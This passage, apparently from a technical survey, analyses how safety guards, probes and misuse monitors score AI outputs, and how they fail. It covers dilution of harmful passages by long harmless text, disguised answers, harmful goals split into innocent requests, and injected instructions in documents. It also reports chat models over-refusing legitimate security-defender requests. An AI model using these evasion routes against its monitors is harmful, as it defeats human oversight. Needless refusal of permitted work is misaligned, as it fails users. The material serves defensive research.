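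Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) report in *Shortcut Learning in Safety* that guards rely heavily on keywords that happen to correlate with the training labels, and that accuracy falls when those keywords change. Lek and colleagues tested guards on harmless prompts containing one, two or three words typical of prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). Between prompts with one such word and prompts with three, false flags rose from 2 to 12 for Granite Guardian and from 0 to 4 for Qwen3Guard, out of about 113 prompts each time. These counts are small, and the test covered prompts rather than answers.

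Activation probes may have the same weakness. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of linear probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after the experimenters removed the telltale vocabulary. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so a probe that could no longer tell them apart would have an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that the harmful text got the lower score in at least about 90% of such pairs. Removing the vocabulary must therefore have left or created some cue that made harmful texts score lower than harmless ones. The result is stronger evidence that the probes depend on vocabulary than of how well a probe would work on ordinary text.

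A developer can look for trigger words before training. When McKenzie and colleagues first asked GPT-4o for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too much on particular words. They changed how they generated examples and then applied a bag-of-words classifier, which uses only the words in a text and ignores their order. If one or two words are enough for such a simple classifier to label a text confidently, a probe can learn to rely on them too. They removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" had too much influence.

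The best-known figure on trigger words comes from a Scale AI study of chat models, not guardrails. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 requests from students defending computer systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 30.5 percent of the requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others, a ratio of 2.72. The two groups contained different requests, not reworded versions of the same ones, so some of the difference may come from the tasks. For instance, the models refused 34.3 percent of requests for malware analysis and none for log analysis.

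*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) cautiously attributes the refusals to surface-level cues in the wording. A classifier given only whether a request contained the listed attack words or a claim of authorisation predicted refusals with an AUROC of 0.572, barely better than chance. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall content, reached 0.827. The models were therefore not simply matching a short list of words. But embeddings also contain information about vocabulary, so the result doesn't show that the models responded to the purpose of the request rather than its wording.

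A rewriting experiment in the same paper gives a cleaner comparison. When the researchers removed statements such as "I'm on the blue team" from requests that claimed authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent, so the claims had made refusal more likely.

### Tracing a score to words and components

To see which words matter in a particular case, a developer can remove them one at a time and score the text again. If s is the score of the full text and s⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ the score with word i hidden, the contribution of that word is

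Δᵢ = s − s⁽⁻ⁱ⁾.

A large positive value means that the word pushed the score towards "unsafe". The method needs one extra pass for every word. Reading the guard's attention weights instead takes less computation. These weights indicate how much the guard uses each word to reach its verdict, but a word can receive attention without changing the score.

Lek and colleagues compared the two methods on LLaDA-Guard by replacing the words that each one ranked highest in unsafe prompts. With the smallest number of replacements they allowed, 37.6 percent of the prompts became safe when the words were chosen by hiding, compared with 21.3 percent when they were chosen by attention. However, Qwen3Guard classified the rewritten prompts, so some of these successes may only reflect the removal of words that trigger Qwen3Guard. In a long answer, hiding one word may also have little effect because the words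 around it carry the same information. Hiding whole sentences makes more sense for testing whether the score depends on the harmful passage or on something before it.

A developer with access to a guard's internal states can look for features instead of words. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It approximates an activation vector x as x̂ = z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + …, where each f is a feature and nearly all the z values are zero. Training keeps the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. *SAFER* (2025) applies this to reward models, which score answers during the training of a chat model. It compares a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt, selects the features whose activation differs most, and uses GPT-4o to rate each one's relevance to safety. A developer could make the same comparison on a guard,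 using matched pairs.

*NExT-Guard* (2026) uses such features as token-by-token safety signals in a streaming guard, so one can see which words activate an "unsafe" feature. A feature's description may still be wrong. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) avoids choosing features by their descriptions and concludes that using single features to explain behaviour "remains quite challenging".

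Switching off part of a guard gives stronger evidence, because it tests whether that part causes the error. Feng and colleagues searched seven guards for the attention heads and neurons that made them respond to a refusal at the start of a harmful answer. Switching off between 0.7 and 8.6 percent of these components cut the average failure rate on WildGuardTest from 16.4 to 3.4 percent, while the average F1 on unchanged answers fell only from 75.3 to 75.0. The five guards that also label refusals could still recognise genuine ones, so recognising a refusal and treating it as proof of safety seem to depend on partly different components.

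Developers without access to a guard's internals can test what it relies on by editing the answers and comparing its scores. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) used GPT-4o to try to make unsafe answers safe. Some of its edits replaced a dangerous item with a harmless one or made the instructions less specific, which should lower a guard's score. In at least one case, GPT-4o only added a note that the scenario was fictional. If a guard's score falls after such an edit, the guard is responding to framing. Someone therefore has to check that each edit removed the harm before drawing conclusions from it.

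### Diagnosing one's own guard

These methods vary greatly in cost, so it is sensible to start with those that need only the guard's scores and existing answers.

1. Check the labels of the guard's apparent errors. In a review of 3,107 errors by an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0, Lenin and colleagues judged 66.6 percent to be genuine; most of the rest came from wrong labels or a different policy. The two kinds of error may need different amounts of checking. For the developers' earlier input guardrail, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels but only 3 percent of the false alarms. Developers who review their own guard have a reason to blame the labels, so a second reviewer should see the answers without the guard's verdict.

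2. Record the score at the first token and the position of the first flag. If many false alarms occur within the first few tokens, the guard is probably judging the prompt. For harmful answers with a known onset, count how many first flags come before it. A guard that reads only finished answers has no such record, but its developer can give it the prompt with just the first sentence of the answer.

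3. Keep a harmless answer fixed and change the prompt from safe to unsafe. Use answers that make sense with both prompts, and then do the same with harmful answers. The harmless answers reveal false alarms that the prompt causes, and the harmful ones show whether an innocent-looking prompt can hide harm.

4. Run matched pairs in which the harm begins partway through, and report all four outcomes instead of accuracy alone. Many pairs with the same verdict on both answers suggest a shared cue, while many backwards pairs suggest confusion about the content. Both answers should come from the same generator. With 100 pairs, a share near 50 percent is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so a few dozen pairs will reveal only a large problem. The pairs are worth keeping as a standing test for later versions.

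5. Change one suspected cue at a time. Replace a trigger word with a neutral synonym, remove a refusal or disclaimer, or have another model paraphrase the answer. Make a neutral change of similar length as a control, and compare the two effects on the score as well as on the verdict, because a score can move a long way without crossing the threshold.

6. Remove the operational detail from harmful answers and leave the topic, opening and style alone. The score should fall clearly. If it hardly moves, the guard is relying on something else, even if it flagged every one of the original answers.

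7. Look for the suspected cue in the training data by counting how often it occurs with each label. A bag-of-words classifier can do this for vocabulary, and a simple table can do it for refusals, generators and the position of the onset. If a cue nearly always has the same label, the developer needs examples with the opposite label before retraining. After retraining, the tests should include answers from a source that played no part in the correction, since the guard may have learned the style of the new examples instead.

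## Why harmless text lowers the score of a harmful passage

A guard can detect a harmful passage and still pass the answer that contains it. A guard that scores every token produces hundreds of scores for one answer, and the rule that combines them determines how much the harmless tokens can offset the harmful ones. Guards that generate a single label have no explicit rule for combining scores, but they can also miss a harmful passage in a long text.

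Suppose a guard scores a 200-token answer that contains a harmful passage of 40 consecutive tokens. It gives each harmful token a logit of +3 and each harmless token a logit of −3. The sigmoid function turns these into scores of 0.95 and 0.05, so the guard classifies every token correctly. On its own, the harmful passage would score 0.95 under every rule described here.

### Rules for combining token scores

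The simplest rule is the mean. For an answer with token logits z₁ to zₙ, it is

(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) / n.

In the example, the mean logit is (40 × 3 − 160 × 3) / 200 = −1.8, which gives a score of 0.14, so a guard with a threshold of 0.5 passes the answer. In general, if a share f of the tokens is harmful, the mean logit is 3f − 3(1 − f) = 6f − 3, and the score rises above 0.5 only when more than half of the answer is harmful. Averaging the scores instead of the logits gives 0.23, which is also well below the threshold.

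If the guard updates the mean as the answer arrives, the score also depends on where the harmful passage appears. When the harmful passage comes first, the running mean starts at +3 and the guard flags the answer immediately. When the passage follows 80 harmless tokens, the running mean peaks at −1, a score of 0.27. When it comes last, the mean never rises above −1.8. In the usual collections, nearly all harmful answers are harmful from the first token, so a guard with this rule could do well on a benchmark and still miss most mixed answers.

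The maximum uses only the highest logit, max(z₁, …, zₙ). In the example it is 3, and adding harmless text before or after the passage does not change it.

A rolling mean averages only the last M tokens:

rₜ = (zₜ₋ₘ₊₁ + … + zₜ) / M.

The guard then uses the highest rₜ in the answer. With a window of 16 tokens, the average is 3k/8 − 3 when the window contains k harmful tokens. The average reaches 0 at the eighth harmful token, and the score passes the 0.5 threshold at the ninth. From the sixteenth on, the window contains only harmful text and the score is 0.95. The passage in the example is long enough to fill the window, so the rolling mean reaches the same score as the maximum, but 15 tokens later.

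An exponential moving average gives recent tokens more weight without a fixed window:

mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁.

With α = 0.5, the latest token has half the weight, the one before it a quarter, and so on. If the average has settled at −3 before the passage begins, it rises to 3 − 6 × 0.5ᵏ after k harmful tokens. The score is 0.50 after one harmful token, 0.82 after two and 0.90 after three. Again, the guard uses the highest value. The guard stores only one number to compute this average, whereas a rolling mean requires it to store the last M logits.

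Attention weighting lets a probe learn which tokens should count. The probe computes a second number sₜ for each token and takes a weighted average:

(e^(s₁)z₁ + … + e^(sₙ)zₙ) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(sₙ)).

If the probe has learned to give harmful tokens 20 times the weight of harmless ones, the weighted average in the example is (2,400 − 480) / (800 + 160) = 2.0, which gives a score of 0.88. But the small weights of the harmless tokens add up. More than 800 harmless tokens outweigh the passage, and 16,000 lower the score to 0.06.

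Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, show that a probe can update this average during writing without going back over earlier tokens. Each new token moves the average towards its own logit by a fraction β:

new average = old average + β(zₜ − old average).

For attention weighting, β is the weight of the new token divided by the sum of all weights so far. The plain mean uses the same formula with β = 1/t, and the exponential moving average uses it with β fixed at α. Dilution occurs under the mean and attention weighting because β tends to shrink as the answer grows, so a harmful passage that arrives late moves the average less. Under the exponential moving average, a token has the same influence wherever it occurs.

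Kramár and colleagues also introduce MultiMax, which extends the maximum to several heads. Each head scores the tokens with its own learned weights, and the probe adds up the highest value from each head:

max(z₁,₁, …, z₁,ₙ) + … + max(z_H,₁, …, z_H,ₙ).

The first index is the head and the second is the token. If two heads each give +1.5 to harmful tokens and −1.5 to harmless ones, the sum in the example is 3. The heads' highest values may come from different tokens, so MultiMax can combine two pieces of evidence that are far apart.

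The table shows the result of applying each rule to the example, to the same passage among 16,000 harmless tokens, and to a harmless answer in which the guard wrongly gives one token a logit of +3.

| Rule | 40 harmful and 160 harmless tokens | 40 harmful and 16,000 harmless tokens | One wrongly scored token among 199 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Attention weighting, 20 to 1 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
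| Rolling mean, 16 tokens | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Exponential moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| MultiMax, two heads | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95, or 0.50 if only one head is wrong |

### The price of the maximum

Using the maximum token score keeps harmless text from lowering the score, but it also means that any single token in a harmless answer can cause a false alarm. Suppose the guard wrongly gives a high score to 1 in 10,000 harmless tokens, and that these errors are independent. The chance that a harmless answer of n tokens contains at least one error is then 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

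| Length of the harmless answer | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 2% |
| 2,000 tokens | 18% |
| 20,000 tokens | 86% |

To bring the rate for 20,000-token answers back to 2 percent, the guard could spike on only 1 token in a million. Real spikes are not independent, because a word that triggers the guard once will often recur in the same answer. This concentrates the spikes in fewer answers, so the true rates are lower than the calculated ones. The true rates still rise with length, so a threshold that works for short answers can be too low for long ones.

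Smoothing reduces the problem by requiring high scores on several neighbouring tokens, but it works well only against isolated errors. If the guard needed two mistaken high scores in a row and such errors were independent, it would flag only about 0.02 percent of harmless 20,000-token answers. But neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so a guard that wrongly gives one a high score may well do the same for the next. If a second error followed each error half the time, the guard would flag about 39 percent of these answers.

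Cunningham and colleagues averaged the logits over 16 tokens when training their probe, but used an exponential moving average when running it because that was more convenient to compute. They argue that one spurious activation should not flag a whole exchange, and that genuine harm should produce consistent evidence over many tokens. In their tests, a probe trained with neither smoothing nor a special training loss missed the most attacks. Adding either one reduced the number missed, and adding both reduced it further. These tests varied smoothing during training, so they are only indirect evidence about its effect when the probe classifies an exchange.

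The argument for smoothing holds only if the harm is sustained. It may not be in a very short answer, since a few words may be enough to answer a dangerous question, or when the harmful material is broken up by harmless text that takes up part of every window. In both cases, the rolling mean can dilute the harm as the mean over the whole answer does, but on a smaller scale. A shorter window loses less of the harmful signal but also removes fewer false spikes.

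### Probes trained on short prompts and tested on long ones

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured these effects on very long texts. They trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. All but 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were short attacks or short ordinary requests. For each type of probe, they trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on a separate validation set. They set the threshold on that same set, which contained only short prompts, and counted a false alarm ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

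The long test prompts were mostly harmless program code. In the attacks, a harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before its last block. The harmless prompts paired an ordinary coding request with code in the same way and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
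| Attention weighting | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Exponential moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| MultiMax | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% |
| Rolling mean with attention weights | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention weighting, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The first and third rows make the cleanest comparison because Kramár and colleagues trained the moving-average probe as an ordinary mean probe and switched to the moving average only when they used it. The two rules perform about equally well on short attacks. On long ones, the mean misses nearly all the attacks, while the moving average catches nearly all of them but flags more than one harmless prompt in eight. The moving average also flagged 75 percent of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8 percent for the mean. With α at 0.5, the last two tokens have three quarters of the weight,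 so this average does little smoothing.

Attention weighting missed 87.88 percent of the long attacks, even though it was one of the better rules on short ones. This fits the worked example, in which a 20-to-1 weighting is ample for 160 harmless tokens but far too small for 16,000. The paper describes the weakness on long text as overtriggering, but the results show missed attacks and no false alarms. When the researchers added long prompts to the training data, the misses fell to 1.34 percent, but the training cost 22 times as much.

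The rolling mean with attention weights avoids most of that burden. It takes the highest attention-weighted average across windows of 10 tokens, so text outside a window doesn't affect the weights within it. Kramár and colleagues chose this probe for their further experiments. They also gave the design problem to AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from an attention probe, it produced designs that use maxima, although its feedback included results on long prompts.

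A MultiMax probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82 percent of the harmless long prompts, compared with about 1 percent of ordinary short ones. Adding more maxima increased these false positives because each head adds its highest value to the sum, and a long text contains more tokens that could mislead each head.

The large differences in the table are more reliable than the exact percentages. Nearly all the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests a test of about 231 prompts, although the paper's appendix lists larger numbers. The difference between 1.73 and 3.03 percent would then be the difference between four misses and seven. The miss rates also depend on the threshold. When Kramár and colleagues set it with missed attacks weighted a fifth as heavily as before, the rolling probe missed 9.96 percent of the long attacks and flagged 0.37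 percent of the harmless prompts. The mean and plain attention weighting still missed more than 90 percent of the long attacks.

The study covers prompts, not answers, and did not test whether a probe could stop an answer partway. The same arithmetic applies to answers, and under the plain mean, 160 harmless tokens were enough for the harmful passage in the example to go undetected. Few answers come near 900,000 tokens, however, so the losses in an output guardrail should usually be smaller. The results are good evidence of how the rules compare, but not of how many harmful answers a guard would miss.

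### When averaging works better than the maximum

McKenzie and colleagues found nearly the opposite ranking. On their test for high-stakes conversations, attention weighting, the plain mean and a softmax rule did best, while the maximum and a 40-token rolling mean generally did worse. Using only the last token's score consistently did poorly.

The softmax rule weights each token by its own logit, using e^(z/φ), where φ is the temperature. As φ approaches zero the rule becomes the maximum, and as φ grows it becomes the mean. At φ = 5, the value they used, the example above has a combined logit of −0.28 and a score of 0.43. At φ = 1 the score is 0.95. The temperature therefore lets a developer choose a point between the two extremes, although the right value depends on how widely a probe's logits spread.

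McKenzie and colleagues explain their ranking by noting that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it, while the maximum depends only on the highest-scoring token. In one of their examples, the word "jammer" had a high value, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. On a medical dataset, the maximum and the rolling mean did nearly as well as the higher-ranked methods, possibly because a few specific words determine the label there.

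The two studies also used texts of different lengths and measured success differently. McKenzie and colleagues used texts of at most about 4,000 tokens, so much less dilution was possible. They compared probes mainly by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold and can therefore be high despite dilution. If the passage in the example appeared in a 2,000-token answer, the mean logit would be −2.88, compared with −3 for a wholly harmless answer. The harmful answer ranks higher, so the AUROC could be perfect, but no threshold chosen on short answers would catch it. Kramár and colleagues applied thresholds chosen on short prompts to long ones, as an operator does when using one threshold for all answers.

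Kramár and colleagues also tried their probes on ordinary classification tasks, where the training and test texts came from the same source. Attention weighting did at least as well as the other rules on these tasks, with a median AUROC of 0.983 compared with 0.979 for MultiMax. Averaging therefore does worse on long text largely because the text in use differs from the training text.

For an output guardrail, the policy usually determines whether to use a maximum or a mean. If one harmful passage makes the whole answer unsafe, the verdict should depend on the worst passage, so a maximum over tokens or short windows fits. A mean suits properties of the whole answer, such as its general tone. A maximum can still reflect context, because each token's score can take into account everything the guard has processed up to that point. But the quality of each score matters more with a maximum, because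 no averaging corrects errors.

### A stopping rule that also works on short answers

HaloGuard 2.0 stops an answer when one token's score reaches 0.975 or two consecutive tokens' scores reach 0.70. This rule is a compromise between using the maximum score and smoothing the scores. In the worked example, the harmful tokens score 0.95, which is too low for the first condition, but the second condition stops the answer at the second harmful token. A single wrong score of 0.95 in a harmless answer has no effect. The 16-token rolling mean passes a threshold of 0.5 only after nine harmful tokens, so the two-part rule reacts much sooner.

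Lenin and colleagues required that any rule for the English guard be able to flag a harmful answer of one to three tokens. Rules that need a long run of high scores, or that average over a window, could not do this, though they did well on benchmarks. Very short harmful answers are so rare in most test sets that missing them hardly affects F1. The pair condition comes from Qwen3Guard-Stream, which requires a second high score before it flags anything. Lenin and colleagues added the single-token condition for short answers.

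Their multilingual guard does not meet this requirement. It flags an answer after three consecutive scores of at least 0.675, so it cannot flag a harmful answer of one or two tokens. Before its corrective training, the English guard worked best with a different rule, which required one score of at least 0.91 or three in a row of at least 0.86. An operator should not copy these numbers to another guard, because two guards can spread their scores differently over the same scale from 0 to 1.

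Harmless text does not directly affect the result of this rule, whether it comes before or after the harmful passage. But harmless text before the passage can lower the passage's token scores, because each token's score depends on the text that precedes it. A guard may therefore give the same passage lower scores after a long harmless introduction than at the start of an answer, and a stopping rule cannot correct for this.

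### Guards that write one label

A guard that reads the finished answer and writes "safe" or "unsafe" uses attention, as most language models do. At the position where it writes the label, each attention head averages information from the earlier tokens, rather than token scores, using weights of the same exponential form as in an attention probe. If a head gives each harmful token 20 times the weight of a harmless one, the 40-token harmful passage gets 83 percent of the total weight when the answer also contains 160 harmless tokens, and 5 percent when it contains 16,000.

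A real guard has many attention heads in many layers, and an early layer can condense a harmful passage into a strong signal that a later layer retrieves. Harmless text therefore doesn't have to lower the passage's score. How much it does should depend on how capable the model is and whether it has learned to search long texts. Guards trained mainly on short answers get little practice at searching long ones.

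Some evidence comes from the Gemini study, in which Kramár and colleagues tested probes and also asked three general models to classify the prompts.

| Model | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.01% | 13.42% | 0.2% |

The short and long tests used different attacks, so a small change between the columns means little. But all three models received the same prompts, and only Flash Lite, the lightest, got much worse. This suggests that a whole-text classifier can miss most harmful requests in long material even without explicit averaging, and that a stronger model can largely avoid this. These were general models reading prompts, so the figures do not apply directly to dedicated guards reading answers.

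A guard may fail on long text because the harmful share has become too small, or because it handles long inputs badly whatever they contain. *LongGuard* (2026) separates these causes with a test that hides harmful material in texts of about 250 to 32,000 tokens and varies the material's type and position. In one version, harmless text supplies the extra length, so the harmful share falls. In the paired version, repeating the harmful material adds length without diluting it. Dilution is the problem if a guard fails only in the first version, while failure in both shows a problem with length itself. *LongGuard* also describes corrections that need no retraining and reports that they restore detection on long text across five benchmarks, though some need more computation than others.

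The remedy depends on whether the cause is length or dilution. If length itself is the problem, the developer can train on longer texts or divide the answer into shorter pieces. Dividing the answer also helps with dilution, because a harmful passage makes up a larger share of a short piece than of the whole answer.

### Length limits and windows

Every guard also has a length beyond which its scores are untested or unavailable. Lenin and colleagues trained HaloGuard 2.0 at a length of 2,048 tokens, and the policy text and the user's prompt take up part of that. They had it score long answers in two windows, one at the start and one at the end, because an earlier version missed harmful material that followed a long harmless stretch. Where the windows overlap, the guard keeps the higher of the two scores for each token.

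If an answer is too long for the two windows to cover, the guard does not score the middle. The second window's final position is also unknown until the answer ends, so if an operator wants to stop long answers partway, that window has to move along as the text arrives.

If answers regularly exceed the limit, an operator can cover them completely with overlapping windows. If each window holds 2,048 tokens and shares 512 with the next, a 10,000-token answer needs seven windows, and any harmful passage of up to 512 tokens lies entirely inside at least one of them. This also works for guards that output a single label, because they can label each window separately.

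Flagging an answer when any window is judged harmful again means using the maximum score, so longer harmless answers are wrongly flagged more often. If the guard wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless windows and its errors are independent, it flags about 7 percent of harmless answers with seven windows. The operator therefore has to set the threshold using answers of realistic length, split into the same windows as in deployment. A window from the middle of an answer also lacks the text before it, so the guard should receive the user's prompt with every window, and perhaps a short summary of the earlier text.

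## Harm that cannot be seen in the answer alone

A window cut from the middle of a long answer can leave out the text that explains it. Some answers also depend on earlier messages, even when the guard processes the whole answer. For example, "Yes, the second one works better, but use twice as much" is ordinary advice about baking powder but could be dangerous in reply to a different question.

An output-only classifier scores only the text of the answer, so the same text gets the same score in a harmless conversation and in a harmful one. Suppose a reply appears in 1,000 conversations and is harmful in 10 of them. The most accurate score is 0.01, and the classifier can either flag all 1,000 or miss all 10. A larger model or more training data would not help, because nothing in the classifier's input distinguishes the harmful uses from the harmless ones.

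Short replies are the simplest example. In a longer conversation, earlier messages may have given ordinary words a special meaning, or the last answer may supply only the missing piece of a task. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that many kinds of disguised text can be understood without the prompt, so a developer can train an output-only classifier to recognise those.

Adding a separate input classifier doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a prompt is harmless with nearly every answer it receives, and an answer is harmless after nearly every prompt, but the two together are harmful. The input classifier should pass the prompt and the output classifier should pass the answer, so the system passes the harmful pair. To catch it without flagging many harmless exchanges, a classifier has to read the prompt and answer together.

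### The exchange classifier and its red-team test

The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues describe first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier would. As the model writes, the classifier rescores the prompt and the whole answer so far each time a new batch of tokens arrives. It caches its intermediate results for text it has already processed, which keeps the computation manageable. The team used their ordinary input classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, which also worked on whole exchanges without special training.

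The second look can also help detect a harmful request in the prompt. An input classifier may miss a request that is scattered through a long prompt, but the model often has to piece it together to answer it.

Outside testers tested the design by looking for a single method that would make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published counts.

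| | Separate input and output classifiers | Exchange classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team queries | 695,000 | 226,000 |
| High-risk vulnerabilities | 13 | 2 |
| Rate per 1,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.0088 |
| 95% Poisson interval for the rate | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Vulnerabilities that worked on all eight questions | 4 | 1 |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 150 |
| Refusals on production traffic | 0.073% | 0.038% |
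| Guarded model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half the other system's, but the intervals overlap almost completely. Intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is better to compare the counts directly. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the exchange classifier would have two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about one time in four. This calculation assumes the vulnerabilities are independent, but testers build on their earlier attempts, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

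The two systems also guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier tests had shown that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A more serious difference is the size of the classifier that reads the answers. The older system used a model smaller than Haiku, and replacing it with a Haiku-sized one caused the 50 percent increase in cost. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the larger model rather than the context. A cleaner test would run the same classifier with and without the prompt.

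A later cascade of exchange classifiers had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as the single exchange classifier. The two together had seven in 795,000, and chance alone would produce a split this favourable to exchange classifiers about 8 percent of the time. But the questions, the payments to testers and the underlying classifiers had all changed by then. A stronger reason than these counts for reading the prompt is that whether an answer is harmful can depend on what was asked.

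### What disguise costs the person who uses it

Disguising an exchange tends to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2 percent correctly in plain language, 32.3 percent under one form of disguise and 49 percent under another. Since guessing among four options would score 25 percent, the first disguise removed about 85 percent of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

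The first disguise reduced the model's ability so much that an answer that got past the guardrail would often be too unreliable to use. The second reduced it by 17 points less, so the team takes limited comfort from the result. The difference suggests that the loss depends on the disguise, and that attackers could find others that preserve more of the model's ability.

The test covered only two disguises and one model, so it doesn't establish a minimum loss of accuracy, and a more capable model may lose less. Both disguises could be understood without the prompt, so the figures don't measure the loss from a disguise that makes sense only with it. However, multiple-choice accuracy may understate the damage to a long procedure, in which one wrong step can spoil the result.

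### Judging the answer when the prompt is visible

The matched-pair experiment showed that a guard that reads the prompt can learn to predict the verdict from it. In the red-team comparison, the exchange classifier refused less production traffic than the older system. This lower average is reassuring about ordinary use, but it can hide many false alarms on sensitive subjects.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) separates a monitor's input from what it rates. The monitors are general language models that rate the conversations of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). In one part of the benchmark, the user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. The table gives the results with Gemma 4 26B as the monitor and a false positive rate of at most 10 percent. A flag is on time if it comes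 between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal.

| What the monitor sees | What it judges | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation | The intent behind the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| The whole conversation | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% |

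Seeing the whole conversation raised recall by about 17 points for the monitor that judged intent and about 16 points for the one that judged only the agent's action. The timing figures are less reliable. The intent monitor often flagged the user's message just before the first harmful step, and once Pramod and colleagues allowed for that, its timing was about as good as the action monitor's. They also chose the timing thresholds on the test data, which makes all three figures somewhat optimistic.

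The choice of what to judge mattered much more when the harmful instruction was in a document or message that the agent read. In these conversations, the same instruction was present whether the agent obeyed it or ignored it. Both monitors read the whole conversation, but the one that judged intent had an AUROC of 0.521, close to chance, while the one that judged actions reached 0.985.

Judging actions did not fully solve the problem. Pramod and colleagues also replaced the agent's first harmful step in harmful conversations with a refusal. With most of the models tested as monitors, the version that judged actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these refusals. The version that judged intent usually gave the refusal message between 8.0 and 9.3 on a suspicion scale from 1 to 10. A single model, Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages, so the rates may differ for real agents. For a guardrail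 on chat answers, the safer lesson is to give the classifier the conversation, tell it to judge the latest answer, and include refusals of alarming requests in the test.

A guard can also report the two judgements separately. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, label each conversation once for intent and once for content. A harmful request that the model refuses is positive for intent and negative for content. A harmless request that brings up harmful material from a retrieved document is the reverse. The operator can then block harmful content and merely record harmful intent. Both labels consider the full conversation, since a reply that seems benign alone can be harmful in context. Their experiments measure how consistently language models apply the labels, so we don't yet know whether a guard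 with two outputs would miss less harm.

### What an activation probe may add

A model that writes an accurate answer in disguised terms presumably has to keep track of what the terms stand for. If its activations represent those meanings, a probe could detect harm that doesn't appear in the words.

The available evidence is indirect. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe with two separate classifiers, and also averaged the probe's logits with those of the larger classifier. This combination let through fewer attacks than the probe or the larger classifier alone, and fewer than a pair of separate classifiers. The larger classifier's scores correlated less with the probe's than with the smaller classifier's. The team chose the weights for the average using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

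This is good evidence that the probe and the classifier make partly different mistakes. It does not establish that the probe can detect disguised harm, because the results pool all kinds of attack, and two detectors built so differently would probably make different mistakes anyway. The earlier finding that linear probes failed once telltale vocabulary was gone is also evidence against that ability. A direct test would rewrite plainly worded harmful answers in disguised terms with the same meaning and compare how far each detector's score falls.

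### Theoretical limits of filtering

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, argue that no filter on outputs alone can enforce a rule about meaning. They assume that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user asks for, that the filter has no information about which one the user chose, and that a harmful text is still harmful after a transformation the user can undo. If the filter forbids one text, it must then forbid every other text, because any of them could be a transformed version of the forbidden one. The filter therefore has to permit everything or forbid everything.

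The proof is valid, but it assumes that a guardrail must be certain. Guardrails work with probabilities, and a paragraph about pruning roses is almost never a weapon recipe in disguise. A transformation that turned one particular recipe into one particular paragraph about roses would have to contain most of the recipe, so the user would already need to know it. More general transformations don't have this problem, but current models make mistakes when applying them, as the GPQA results illustrate. Glukhov and colleagues say that the result doesn't cover a filter that reads inputs and outputs together, and that they didn't consider methods that use the model's internal states.

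They also apply Rice's theorem, a result from the theory of computation which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it behaves in a forbidden way. Reading the prompt does not remove this limit. However, the theorem concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, and it rules out only a method that is right about every program. Virus scanners face the same limit and are still useful.

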